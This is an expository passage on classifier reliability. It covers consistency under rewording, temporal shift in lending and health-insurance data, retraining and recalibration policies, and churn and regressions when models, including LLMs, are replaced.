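*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on ten moral dilemmas, each written in two equivalent versions. Each model gave both versions the same yes-or-no verdict for nine or ten of the dilemmas.

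| Study | What changed | Test size | Consistent after rewording | Identical input repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | The instructions | 1,000 tasks | 99.8% within one level; 84–89% on the same side of the cutoff | No figure |
| Epstein | The question | 15 questions | 67–93% | Two runs of one model agreed on 97.2% of 284 answers |
| Madur | The dilemma | 10 pairs | 90–100% | Verdict varied on 0 to 7 of 100 dilemmas |

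Much of the apparent conflict comes from the scoring rule. Under the one-level rule, a task that moves from 1 to 2 counts as stable. But Garg and colleagues call a task "exposed" to automation if it scores 2 or 3, so the same move changes its classification. Depending on the new wording, only 84.3% to 88.7% of tasks kept their original classification as exposed or not exposed. A lender that turns a rating into approval or refusal should use this figure instead of the 99.8%. The figure still depends on the mix of cases, however. The test used equal numbers of tasks from all four levels, so half of them started at level 1 or 2, next to the cutoff.

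A scoring rule can also be too strict. In an early version of Epstein's benchmark, an answer had to match the key exactly, so a model that wrote "the entire limb" got no credit because the key read "entire_limb". In September 2026 he gave nine such questions a fixed list of options. Wrong answers to these questions, counting only cases where the model had been shown the relevant rule, fell from 107 to 16. Some of that drop may have occurred because recognizing an answer in a list is easier than producing it. The rewording test dates from July, before this change, so some of the inconsistency it found may come from the scoring.

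Sample size accounts for more of the spread. On 15 questions, the worst of the ten models gave ten consistent answers (67%) and the best gave fourteen (93%). Their 95% confidence intervals, about 42% to 85% and about 70% to 99%, overlap, so the two models may not really differ. With only ten pairs, a model that is consistent on all of them could still have a true rate as low as 72%. Ten pairs are therefore too few to support Madur's conclusion that current models are more robust to rewording than older research would have predicted, though the conclusion may be true. Only the 1,000-task test is large enough to estimate a rate to within two or three percentage points.

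### Rewording or repetition

A language model can also give different answers to an identical question. In Epstein's benchmark, two identical runs of one model differed on 8 of 284 answers, even though he had set the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero. Madur asked each question three times, and the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 dilemmas, depending on the model and mode. One inconsistent pair out of ten could therefore easily be run-to-run variation.

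The lender can separate the two effects by running both versions of a letter many times. Let p be the probability that the model approves the original letter on a single run, and q the probability that it approves the reworded one. One run of each gives different decisions with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs of the original letter disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the reworded letter disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two probabilities from the expression above leaves (p − q)².

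Suppose the classifier approves the original letter with probability p = 0.9 and the reworded letter with probability q = 0.7. One run of each letter would then give different decisions 34% of the time. Two runs of the same letter already disagree 30% of the time on average, so the rewording adds only four points. An auditor who ran each letter once would wrongly attribute nearly all of the disagreement to the wording. But the four-point difference understates the effect of the rewording, which cuts the applicant's chance of approval from 90% to 70%, so it is better to estimate p and q directly.

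A model that always gives the same answer to identical input, as TabPFN did, doesn't need this step.

### Remedies and what they cost

Data augmentation is the easiest remedy, but it works best on the changes the developer included in training. Shankar and colleagues tested networks whose training images had extra noise, blur or compression. They were slightly more accurate on the original frames, but the accuracy gap between the original and worst frames grew from 15.0 to 15.6 points on one collection and from 13.2 to 16.6 on the other.

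Consistency training is more direct. The developer gives the model an original case and an altered copy during training and penalizes it whenever its scores for the two differ. This works even on unlabeled cases, so the lender could use the letters of applicants it declined. But if some of the alterations do change the right answer, the penalty teaches the model to ignore useful information. The model may also learn to ignore a change only in cases like the training cases, as happened with augmentation.

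A related method trains a network on altered copies chosen to mislead it, and its drawbacks are easier to see. On the second video collection, a network trained this way had a smaller gap than an ordinary one (10.4 points compared with 13.2), but only because its accuracy on original frames was lower, at 53.6% compared with 57.0%. Its accuracy on the worst frames was also slightly lower, at 43.2% compared with 43.8%. The two networks had different designs, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. In the deletion experiments, such training also made predictions less stable on most datasets.

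Smoothing classifies many slightly altered copies of a case and returns the majority answer, without changing the trained model. With 25 copies, each decision takes 25 times as much computation. A narrow majority can still flip, as it can in a vote among models.

Shifman and Weiss found a way to handle shifts with less computation. Their program scores every possible crop of an image with a fixed formula that depends only on the crop's pixels, then passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the camera moves by one pixel, the same crop is usually still in the picture and has the highest score, so the classifier receives exactly the same pixels as before. Even a randomly chosen formula works. With DINOv2, the share of images whose label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift rose from 93.5% to 98.7%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, because the chosen crop sometimes leaves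 out something useful.

Engineers can also redesign the network to filter out the finest detail before it discards the responses between sampled positions. This filtering, known as anti-aliasing, makes the result depend less on exact position. In the same test, a network called AFC, which uses anti-aliasing, kept its label under every one-pixel shift for 97.3% of images, but its accuracy was only 74.9%. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) applied the idea to vision transformers, a newer design that they describe as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. They report competitive accuracy and better resistance to the worst shifts than other models of similar size.

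There is little evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes language models more consistent. Madur also wrote ten dilemmas in three versions that differed only in a personal detail, such as nationality or religion. With reasoning switched on, the number of dilemmas that received inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for two other models. No model became more consistent on reworded pairs, and two models were each consistent on one fewer pair. Reasoning also added between 33 and 2,639 tokens per answer, depending on the model, and changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of all the dilemmas.

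### Changes nobody thought to test

A model can pass every test in a suite and still fail on a change that the suite doesn't include. AFC's designers proved that its output stays the same under cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other, and it passes that test perfectly. Cameras don't produce such shifts, so Shifman and Weiss let new pixels enter at the edge instead. When they used AFC's output to find the most similar picture, a one-pixel shift changed the result for about one image in ten.

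Wani and colleagues propose using shifts in a model's internal representation of an image as a warning sign. When they changed images, they found large shifts even where the model's answer stayed the same. They interpret this as hidden instability that could alter the answer if the image changed further. The idea is plausible, but the largest shifts came from printing text on the image, which adds real content that a model working properly should register. The measure would be a useful warning only if it predicted which answers later change for no good reason.

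Testers usually learn from failures which changes to add to the list. Koopman's team could have brightened, blurred and shifted its street scenes for months without learning that its system had trouble with yellow raincoats. The lender could reword every letter in many ways and never discover that its model treats scanned letters differently from typed ones.

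## Tests that train on the past and predict later data

A developer can train a classifier on cases up to some date and test it on later cases. The result then includes the effect of every change in the population, the rules and the record-keeping in between, without testers having to think of those changes themselves.

### How a random split hides a change

Suppose the lender adds a feature to its model that records whether an applicant's credit file shows a payment holiday (a period when another bank let her skip payments). In 2023, banks grant payment holidays only to customers in financial difficulty. A new rule then requires banks to offer one to everyone, and in 2024 half of all applicants have taken one. The lender declines anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 20%. For now, we assume we know whether every applicant would have repaid, including those the lender declines.

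| Year | Payment holiday | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yes | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 2023 | No | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| 2024 | Yes | 5,000 | 375 | 7.5% |
| 2024 | No | 5,000 | 375 | 7.5% |

A model trained on the 2023 data declines everyone who has had a payment holiday. Its decisions are correct for 88.5% of the 2023 applicants. Approving everyone would be correct more often, but the lender loses more on a bad loan than on a missed good one, and its threshold reflects this. On the 2024 applicants, the model is correct only 50% of the time, and 4,625 of the 5,000 people it declines would have repaid.

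A random split of both years' records would not reveal this. In the pooled data, 675 of the 6,000 applicants with a payment holiday default, or about 11%, so a model trained on a random share of the records would approve everyone. It would be right in about 92.5% of the held-out cases. That score is correct for a lender that had the 2024 outcomes when it trained its model, but no lender had them at the start of 2024. A chronological split, which trains on 2023 and tests on 2024, gives the 50% that the lender would have experienced.

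A random split is still right for some purposes. *Beyond IID* gives the example of an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions. She can test her model on a random sample because the transactions she wants to check come from the same pool as her training data. A lender, or someone who wants to block fraud as it happens, needs test data from after the training period.

Datasets often lack the timestamps needed to split them chronologically, with earlier data for training and later data for testing. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare models for tables. The data may have changed over time in 53 of them, but only 15 include the necessary timestamps. They then assembled eight dated datasets from industry, including one on loan defaults. Switching from random to chronological splits changed how the methods ranked, and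 XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees, lost much of its lead.

The test set has to be later than the training data, but also choosing the validation set by date can make models perform worse. Developers usually set aside this part of the training data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues used the most recent training records for validation. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the later test set but picked the validation records at random, and the models did better on the test. Reserving the newest records for validation had left the models only older ones to learn from. Methods that predict from the most similar past cases, as the nearest-neighbor rule does, improved the most. Random validation gave unstable results, so Cai and Ye designed a split that also trains on the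 newest records, and it did about as well with less variation.

### Correlations that ended in insurance claims

Changes like the payment holiday also occur in real data. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examines models that predict patients' outcomes over the next three months. One outcome was an inpatient consultation, and heart failure was a strong predictor of it in 2018. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then stopped covering these consultations. The share of heart failure patients who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019, while the share among all patients fell only from 0.52% to 0.35%. For 1,000 heart failure patients, a model that was well calibrated in 2018 would have predicted 75 consultations in 2019, when there would have been 18. The disease had not changed, but heart failure is more common among Medicare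 patients, so the new payment rule affected heart failure patients most.

A change in record-keeping can have a similar effect. Laboratories estimate kidney function with a formula, and between 2017 and 2018 many switched to a newer one. The insurer's data had different codes for results from the two formulas. A model trained in 2017 could correctly predict that a patient would have a low result and still be scored as wrong, because the laboratory had filed the result under the new code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models did equally well on 2018 patients, with an AUC of about 0.91.

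Ji and colleagues found these cases by searching 1,010 tasks, each pairing one of 242 outcomes (diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures) with one year from 2015 to 2020. The records covered over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each task, they trained one model on data from that year and another on data from the year before, and tested both on the same patients from the later year. They counted a shift if the newer model's AUC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant.

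By this standard, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted for the population as a whole. Of these, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic changed who went to the doctor. Laboratory results made up 32 of the other 36, and some of these had shifted only because recording practices changed. In ordinary years, then, a one-year-old model usually ranked patients about as well as a new one, but its decisions may have worsened faster than its rankings. If the odds of an outcome double for every patient, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but many more patients should be above any fixed threshold.

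The search also found at least one affected group of patients in 93.0% of tasks, but this figure is harder to interpret. The search looked for groups on whom the older model did worse, and it could use the outcome itself to define them, as in "people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer". Any two models that disagree will each do better on some group defined this way. For example, the model that gives older men lower scores will be more accurate for those who stay healthy and less accurate for those who fall ill. Testing on new patients doesn't remove this effect. Some of the 93% may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between models, and repeating the search with two models trained on separate samples from a single year would show how much. Ji and colleagues conclude that monitoring a whole population can miss changes that affect part of it. This is plausible, but 93% is probably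 too high an estimate of how often it happens.

### Covariate shift or concept drift

In the lender's example, the new rule caused two changes. More applicants had taken a payment holiday (covariate shift), and a payment holiday no longer indicated a higher risk (concept drift). A researcher can separate the two effects by calculating the old model's accuracy as if only the mix of applicants had changed. In 2023 the model was correct for 30% of the applicants with a payment holiday and 95% of the others. With equal numbers in both groups, as in 2024, its accuracy would have been 62.5%. On this calculation, covariate shift explains the fall from 88.5% to 62.5%, and concept drift explains the further fall to 50%.

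The answer depends on the order of the steps. If the researcher changes the default rates first and keeps the 2023 mix, accuracy falls by only 4.5 points, to 84%, and the change in the mix accounts for the other 34 points. Both calculations are correct, so any estimate of how much one kind of drift contributed to a model's decline depends on a choice like this.

The calculation also requires comparing people with identical features, which is rarely possible in real records. Ji and colleagues had over 15,000 features per patient, so they used indirect methods. To look for covariate shift, they trained a model to tell whether a record came from 2019 or 2020. If such a model does better than chance, the mix of patients has changed, and the features it relies on indicate what changed. With further tests, they found that 781 features had become more or less common. To look for concept drift, they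 compared the weights in models from adjacent years and searched for features whose weight had changed sign.

Neither method can account for features that the records leave out. Suppose more people on parental leave start applying to the lender, and they repay reliably, as applicant E would. The repayment rate among low-income applicants will rise. Because no feature records the leave, this looks like concept drift, even though people on leave repay as they did before.

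### When later cases are harder

Wild-Time, a benchmark from 2022, was an early attempt to measure change over time on several kinds of data, including yearbook portraits, satellite images and hospital records. According to Rubachev and colleagues, performance dropped by an average of about 20% across its five datasets. Such benchmarks usually compare a model's accuracy on data from its training period with its accuracy on later data. A drop can mean that the model is out of date or that the later cases are harder for any model.

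In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) reran two Wild-Time tasks to separate these explanations. In one, a model classifies high-school portraits as male or female. Around 1970, accuracy was 99% on portraits from the training period and 77% on later ones. Iovine and colleagues divided the old model's average accuracy on later years by the accuracy of models trained on those years. The result, which they call the Temporal Adaptation Score, was about 90%, so the retrained models must have been about 86% accurate. Retraining could therefore have recovered about nine of the 22 points that the old model lost. The other 13 were lost because male and female portraits had become harder to tell apart.

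The score makes the old model look better than it was, because guessing gets half of the portraits right. The old model was 27 points better than guessing and the retrained ones were 36 points better, so it kept about 75% of the achievable advantage over guessing, rather than 90%. A retrained model is also an imperfect standard. If few portraits exist from a given year, a model trained on them may do badly because it has too little data, and its low accuracy would look like evidence that the portraits are harder to classify.

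Ji and colleagues also compared old and new models on the same later cases, and found that comparing an old model only with its own earlier performance can mislead in both directions. A 2017 model for a blood-clotting test did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a new model trained on 2018 data did no better, so updating the model would not have helped. A 2019 model for colonoscopies did better in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did better still. Comparisons with earlier performance flagged 72 tasks, but only 37 of those were among the 98 that had shifted.

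Iovine and colleagues estimated how many years pass before a drop in accuracy becomes evident in models trained on satellite images. The average was about six years for most methods, which they interpret as a common limit. But their data ended six years after training, and they recorded seven years whenever no drop had appeared by then. For the one method whose individual results they list, eight of the ten values are sevens. The average therefore mostly reflects the length of the dataset, and the models may have stayed accurate for much longer.

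### Which models hold up

Holzinger and Colletti trained many kinds of network on portraits up to a series of cutoff years and tested each one on portraits from later years. Large convolutional networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, correctly classified nearly 93% of held-out portraits from the training period and about 79% of later ones. Accuracy fell least, by 7.1 points, for a small, simple network that doesn't use the arrangement of pixels, but this network was less accurate in both periods, at 69.3% and about 62%.

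The models with the best held-out scores often declined the most, so Holzinger and Colletti recommend considering the expected time between retrainings when choosing a model. The advice is sound if it means comparing accuracy at the end of that time. Choosing the model that declines least would be a mistake, because the convolutional networks were still 17 points more accurate than the steadiest model on later portraits. They lost this lead only on portraits from the most distant years, where every model's accuracy was close to chance.

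Models' stability over time also varied by task. DeBERTa-v3, a language model pretrained on general text, was the most stable at predicting star ratings from product reviews, but it lost 6.5 points at sorting scientific papers by subject, about twice as much as most other models.

Pretrained models had an unfair advantage in these tests. On the portraits, they lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, but their developers had trained them on large image collections that probably included later fashions. A classifier built on such a model and then trained on portraits up to 1950 may therefore contain information about how people looked in 1990. Holzinger and Colletti make a similar point about the scientific papers, whose vocabulary the underlying language model had already learned. A chronological split guarantees that a model is tested on future data only if its pretraining data are also older than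 the test cases.

The convolutional networks probably lost the most because they relied on details typical of their period. Maps of which pixels most affected the answer show that one network trained on portraits up to 1970 relied mainly on the eyes, while a simpler network used the whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) call it *shortcut learning* when a model relies on rules that work on a standard test but fail under other conditions. The network that recognized chest drains instead of collapsed lungs had learned a shortcut. Hairstyle would be another, since it indicates a student's sex only until fashions change. Holzinger and Colletti did not isolate the details that stopped working, so this explanation is a reasonable guess for the portraits.

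Not every correlation that fails is a shortcut. Heart failure made a consultation more likely in 2018, so it was a valid predictor for the 2018 model to use. A tester could have found the chest-drain shortcut before deployment by looking at patients without drains, but no test on 2018 data could have shown that Medicare was about to change its payment rules.

Gradual changes are easier to prepare for. If wages rise every year, an income that was high in 2010 may be ordinary in 2026. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025) adds a component that rescales, shifts and reshapes each feature according to the date, so that "high income" has roughly the same meaning in every year. On the eight TabReD datasets, this improved a simple neural network by 2.09% on average. The best model with the adjustment had an average rank of 3.50 among 20 methods, ahead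 of CatBoost, a decision-tree method that ranked 4.375 without the adjustment. On the loan-default dataset, however, CatBoost still had the higher AUC (0.862, compared with 0.846). The adjustment relies on past trends continuing, so it would not help with a sudden change such as the new rule on payment holidays.

The tabular foundation models discussed earlier seem to cope with time about as well as older methods do. In *Beyond IID*, they did worse than older methods on datasets with chronological splits, but 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once the researchers controlled for size, the chronological split made no significant difference. This evidence is thin, because only nine or ten of the benchmark's 142 datasets could have had both a chronological split and 100,000 or fewer training rows. The comparison also ranks models against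 each other, so it would not reveal a decline that affected all of them equally.

### When to retrain

A lender that expects drift can retrain on a fixed schedule, retrain when a warning signal appears, or keep the model and recalibrate it. Recalibration takes the least work. It replaces each score with the default rate that the lender recently observed at that score, but leaves the order of applicants unchanged. In the payment-holiday example, complete data from 2024 would give both groups a risk of 7.5%, and the lender would correctly approve everyone. But if long tenure turns from a good sign into a bad one, only retraining can reverse the order, because recalibration can at best give everyone the same risk.

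Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these options on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They treat reliability as a state that the lender observes each year and tries to control. It consists of the model's AUC and its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. Under their policy, the lender first measures how far the features have shifted from those of recent years. If the shift is small, the lender does nothing. If it is moderate, the lender recalibrates only if the calibration error is high. If it is large, the lender retrains, and also recalibrates if either reliability measure is poor.

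The table shows averages for 2010 through 2018. Yearly change is the average year-to-year movement in AUC plus the average year-to-year movement in calibration error. Rahman and Tabassum set the cost of a recalibration at 1 and of a retraining at 5.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Yearly change | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
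| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act on a drift signal | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Acting on the signal meant retraining once and recalibrating twice, and gave about 60% of the AUC improvement from yearly retraining. At the stated prices, these three actions cost 7. The reported cost of 12 probably includes the initial training, which is left out of the table's cost for the model without updates. Yearly recalibration made the predicted probabilities more accurate on average but less steady, apparently because each year's correction partly fitted that year's noise.

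The evidence for the drift signal is weaker than it looks in the table. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they report the results, so a lender that had to choose them in 2010 would probably have done worse. The differences in yearly change are small, and with only nine years of data the margins of error overlap. A low yearly change isn't always desirable, because the measure counts an improvement as instability and would give a perfect score to a model that was equally bad every year. The clearest result is that yearly retraining predicted defaults best. Whether this is worth 45 units of cost depends on what a wrong decision costs the lender and how many decisions about unchanged applicants each retraining reverses.

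### Outcomes that arrive late

Rahman and Tabassum assume that the lender knows by the end of each year which of that year's loans have defaulted. They acknowledge that real lenders have to wait longer to find out. Suppose a lender counts a loan as good if the borrower makes every payment for 12 months. The rule on payment holidays changes in January 2024, and the first complete outcomes under the new rule arrive in January 2025. By then the lender has used an outdated model to decide 10,000 applications.

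Training a model on partial outcomes can make its predictions worse. After six months, the only loans with a certain outcome are those that have defaulted, because the others may still default later. A model trained on these outcomes would overestimate risk. The Catalan prison data had the same flaw.

Drift detectors differ in how soon they can respond. Some, such as ADWIN, can track a model's error rate, but then they can't respond until outcomes are known. Others compare the features of new and old cases, which doesn't require outcomes. This second kind would detect within weeks that the share of applicants with a payment holiday had risen from 10% to 50%. It wouldn't show whether the rise mattered, but it would give someone a reason to investigate. If the same kinds of people apply but those with long tenure start to default, it would detect nothing, because the features haven't changed.

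A model's decisions can prevent some outcomes from being observed. The lender's 2023 model declines everyone with a payment holiday, so in practice nobody learns that 92.5% of them would have repaid in 2024. The lender's records contain only the other applicants, whose default rate rose from 5% to 7.5%. Retraining on those records can't correct the mistake, because they include no borrowers with a payment holiday. To find out, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants at random and accept the resulting defaults.

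### From benchmarks to decisions

Benchmarks have the same limitation. Rahman and Tabassum's dataset contains only loans that a lender granted, so it can't show how any of the policies would have treated the applicants the lender rejected. A benchmark also uses a fixed record of the past, which the model's decisions can't affect. Once a model is in use, applicants who learn that a payment holiday counts against them may stop taking one, and loan officers may start to overrule a model they no longer trust. Either response changes the data used to train the next model.

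Most of these studies report AUC or average accuracy. Readers can't tell from either metric how many people received a wrong decision at the threshold an institution actually uses, or how many of those errors were bad loans approved rather than good applicants refused.

A benchmark also covers only one period, and the rate of change may be different in the next. Ji and colleagues' data had 36 population-level shifts from 2015 to 2019, or about seven a year, and 62 in 2020 alone.

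## Comparisons of a model with its replacement

Before replacing a model, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same cases and list every decision that differs. Changes in the population can't explain the differences, because both models classify identical cases. The developer needs labels only to tell which differences are improvements.

### A better model with new mistakes

Suppose the lender tests both versions on 10,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows. The old model classifies 90% of them correctly and the new one 91%, so errors fall from 1,000 to 900. The two models have 500 errors in common.

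| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,600 | 400 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 |

The update corrects 500 of the lender's decisions and makes 400 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 100 correct decisions. The 400 new errors are negative flips. Churn includes both kinds of change, so it is 900 applicants, or 9%.

As with any two models, the accuracy figures only set limits on churn, which would be 1% if the new model made no new errors and 19% if the models had no errors in common.

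Published rates of negative flips also use different denominators. The 400 flips are 4% of all applicants but 4.4% of the 9,000 whom the old model classified correctly. The two rates can differ widely when the old model is less accurate.

### Why churn makes an update hard to test

*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) treats churn partly as a problem of measurement. If an update changes 0.1% of decisions, the old and new models differ on only ten cases in a test set of 10,000, and only those ten show whether the update helps. At least nine of them must be improvements for the new model to be significantly better by a standard test. Developers therefore often run both models on a very large set of unlabeled cases and pay people to label only those on which the models differ.

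The number of labels a developer needs to confirm that an update is an improvement depends on churn, the share of cases on which the old and new models disagree. If an update raises accuracy from 90% to 91% without introducing new errors, ten labels are enough. If churn is 19% for the same gain, the update corrects only ten errors for every nine it introduces, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that the developer must label almost 1,000 changed cases. According to their table, even that many labels would give only about a 50% chance of confirming the improvement.

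Their remedy changes the labels used to train the new model. Repayment is labelled +1 and default −1, and the old model's score falls between the two. If the old model was right about a borrower, the new target is a weighted average of its score and the true label. If it was wrong, the target is the true label scaled down. Suppose the average is equally weighted and the scaling halves the label. A borrower who repaid and whom the old model scored at +0.2 then gets a target of 0.6, while one who repaid but was scored at −0.4 gets 0.5. The target always has the correct sign, so training never rewards the new model for repeating an error, but the smaller target weakens the push to correct one.

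A more elaborate version prepares the first model for updates that nobody has planned yet. The developer trains a chain of 30 models, each on a random 80% of the data with a few features missing, and encourages each model to make predictions close to those of the one before it. The developer then trains the launch model on all the data, encouraging its predictions to stay close to those of the last model in the chain.

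Cormier and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets with three types of model. The simple version reduced churn in all nine combinations, by 14% to 46%. The new model's accuracy ranged from 0.4 percentage points lower to 0.2 points higher than with ordinary retraining. The chain reduced churn by 28% on average and the simple version by 25%, so the simple version provides most of the benefit.

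More data also helps. The worst-case stability limit discussed earlier doesn't shrink when the lender replaces its whole file, because the effects of the new records could all add up, but Cormier and colleagues proved that they partly cancel on average. For many stable learners, their limit on expected churn between models trained on independent samples is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as many loans would halve it. The proof uses a smoothed form of churn that changes gradually near the threshold, so it doesn't directly limit how many yes-or-no decisions change.

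### Users who know the old model's weaknesses

Many classifiers are used only to advise a person who makes the final decision. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, point out that this person has to learn which cases the model gets wrong. An update can make this knowledge outdated, and the person and the model together may then do worse even though the model alone does better.

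The lender's update from 90% to 91% could have this effect if all 400 of its new errors involved salaried applicants and all 500 of its corrections involved self-employed ones.

| Applicants | Number | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 8,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 800 | 300 |

A loan officer has learned that the old model is reliable for salaried applicants and poor for self-employed ones. She follows its recommendations for salaried applicants and decides the self-employed applications herself, with an error rate of 20%. The model makes 200 errors and she makes 400, for a total of 600 and an accuracy of 94%. If she keeps working this way after the update, the new model makes 600 errors on salaried applicants and she still makes 400, so the total rises to 1,000 and accuracy falls to 90%.

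Learning the new model's weaknesses would help her only a little. If she is wrong about 20% of salaried applicants too, her best policy is now to accept all of the model's advice, which gives 91% accuracy. The new model lacks the old one's strength in the cases where she is weak, so part of the harm would remain even after staff were trained.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the extent to which it preserves what users have learned to rely on. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing errors that the old model did not make and letting the developer decide how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

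One penalty may not suit every user, because users rely on the model for different cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty to each user. In one set of results, choosing the best version for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but gains varied widely. Three of the eight versions made the trade-off worse on average.

### Updates to language models

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers, which are images that the old model classifies correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Two networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of test images. If each network is right on half of those images, replacing one with the other causes negative flips on 5.2% of test images without improving overall accuracy. Replacing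 an early network with a far more accurate one still caused negative flips on about 3% of test images.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) looked for the same effect in language models. It covers five updates within a model family, plus a much larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions from six benchmarks with random variation switched off. The table covers three of the benchmarks. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the share of questions the new model got wrong among those the old model got right.

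| Update | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1; 29.3% | +3.1; 2.6% | +2.8; 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6; 29.1% | +4.8; 8.1% | +2.2; 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8; 28.3% | +12.7; 23.6% | +9.4; 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2; 27.4% | +9.2; 4.2% | +8.5; 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2; 24.7% | +35.6; 4.9% | +15.0; 12.9% |

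On 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the update to Qwen3 made 365 previously correct answers wrong. Accuracy still rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions, so the update must also have corrected about 428 wrong answers. In total, nearly 800 answers changed between right and wrong.

Some of these losses probably reflect lucky guesses by the older model that its replacement didn't repeat, rather than a loss of ability. The older models answered only 28% to 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, without written reasoning. The problem is worse on GPQA, a harder set of questions with four options each. The older models got 28% to 33% of these right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and updates turned as many as 47% of their correct answers into wrong ones. The GSM8K figures are better evidence of lost ability, because a guess is very unlikely to match the numerical answer to a word problem.

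Sheng and Lu then looked for a signal that predicts which answers an update breaks. The simplest candidate is the new model's confidence. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and usually sufficient on school mathematics. Comparisons between versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely improved on the best single signal.

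Broken answers are not always boundary cases, where the old model had low confidence. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence identified the answers that would break fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64.

Most of these tests used only questions that the old model had answered correctly, but a company wouldn't know in advance which questions those were. When Sheng and Lu included all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUC of the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the old one was right.

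### Updates to models that grade search results

Companies also use language models to judge how well a passage answers a search query. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. The October study covers 23 versions from six model lines: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama. Each version graded passages from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct only if it exactly matched a human assessor's. The study used two sets of instructions. With UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and the grade is derived from those ratings.

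Newer versions were not always better. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced UMBRELA's exact agreement with humans from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection, but raised EXAM's from 39.0% to 45.1%. The reported regression rate for this update was 28.0% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. The smallest regression rate that Yu and colleagues highlight is 2.3%, for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash with UMBRELA.

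The 28.0% that Yu and colleagues report must be a share of all passages, not a share of the old model's correct grades, as they describe it. GPT-4o Mini graded about 56% to 60% of passages correctly, so losing 28% of those correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 17 points, but accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points. The updated model therefore got nearly half of the passages wrong that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

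The drop may exaggerate how much worse the new model is at judging relevance. The correlation between its grades and human grades was only slightly lower than the old model's, falling from 0.61 to 0.56 on one collection and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the other. A model that ranks passages almost as well but grades them on a different scale would produce this pattern. If so, recalibrating the grades on a small labeled sample could recover much of the agreement. A company that used GPT-5 Mini with the old cutoff would still get wrong decisions.

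Very small regression rates are also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash tests three times on one collection, and total agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. But individual grades can change even when the total stays steady, so part of the 2.3% could be variation between identical runs.

The paper also warns against returning to an older model to save money. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of grades, whereas moving back broke 21.8%. Moving back breaks exactly the grades that the upgrade corrected, so the difference between the two rates always equals the gain in accuracy and adds no information to the accuracy figures.

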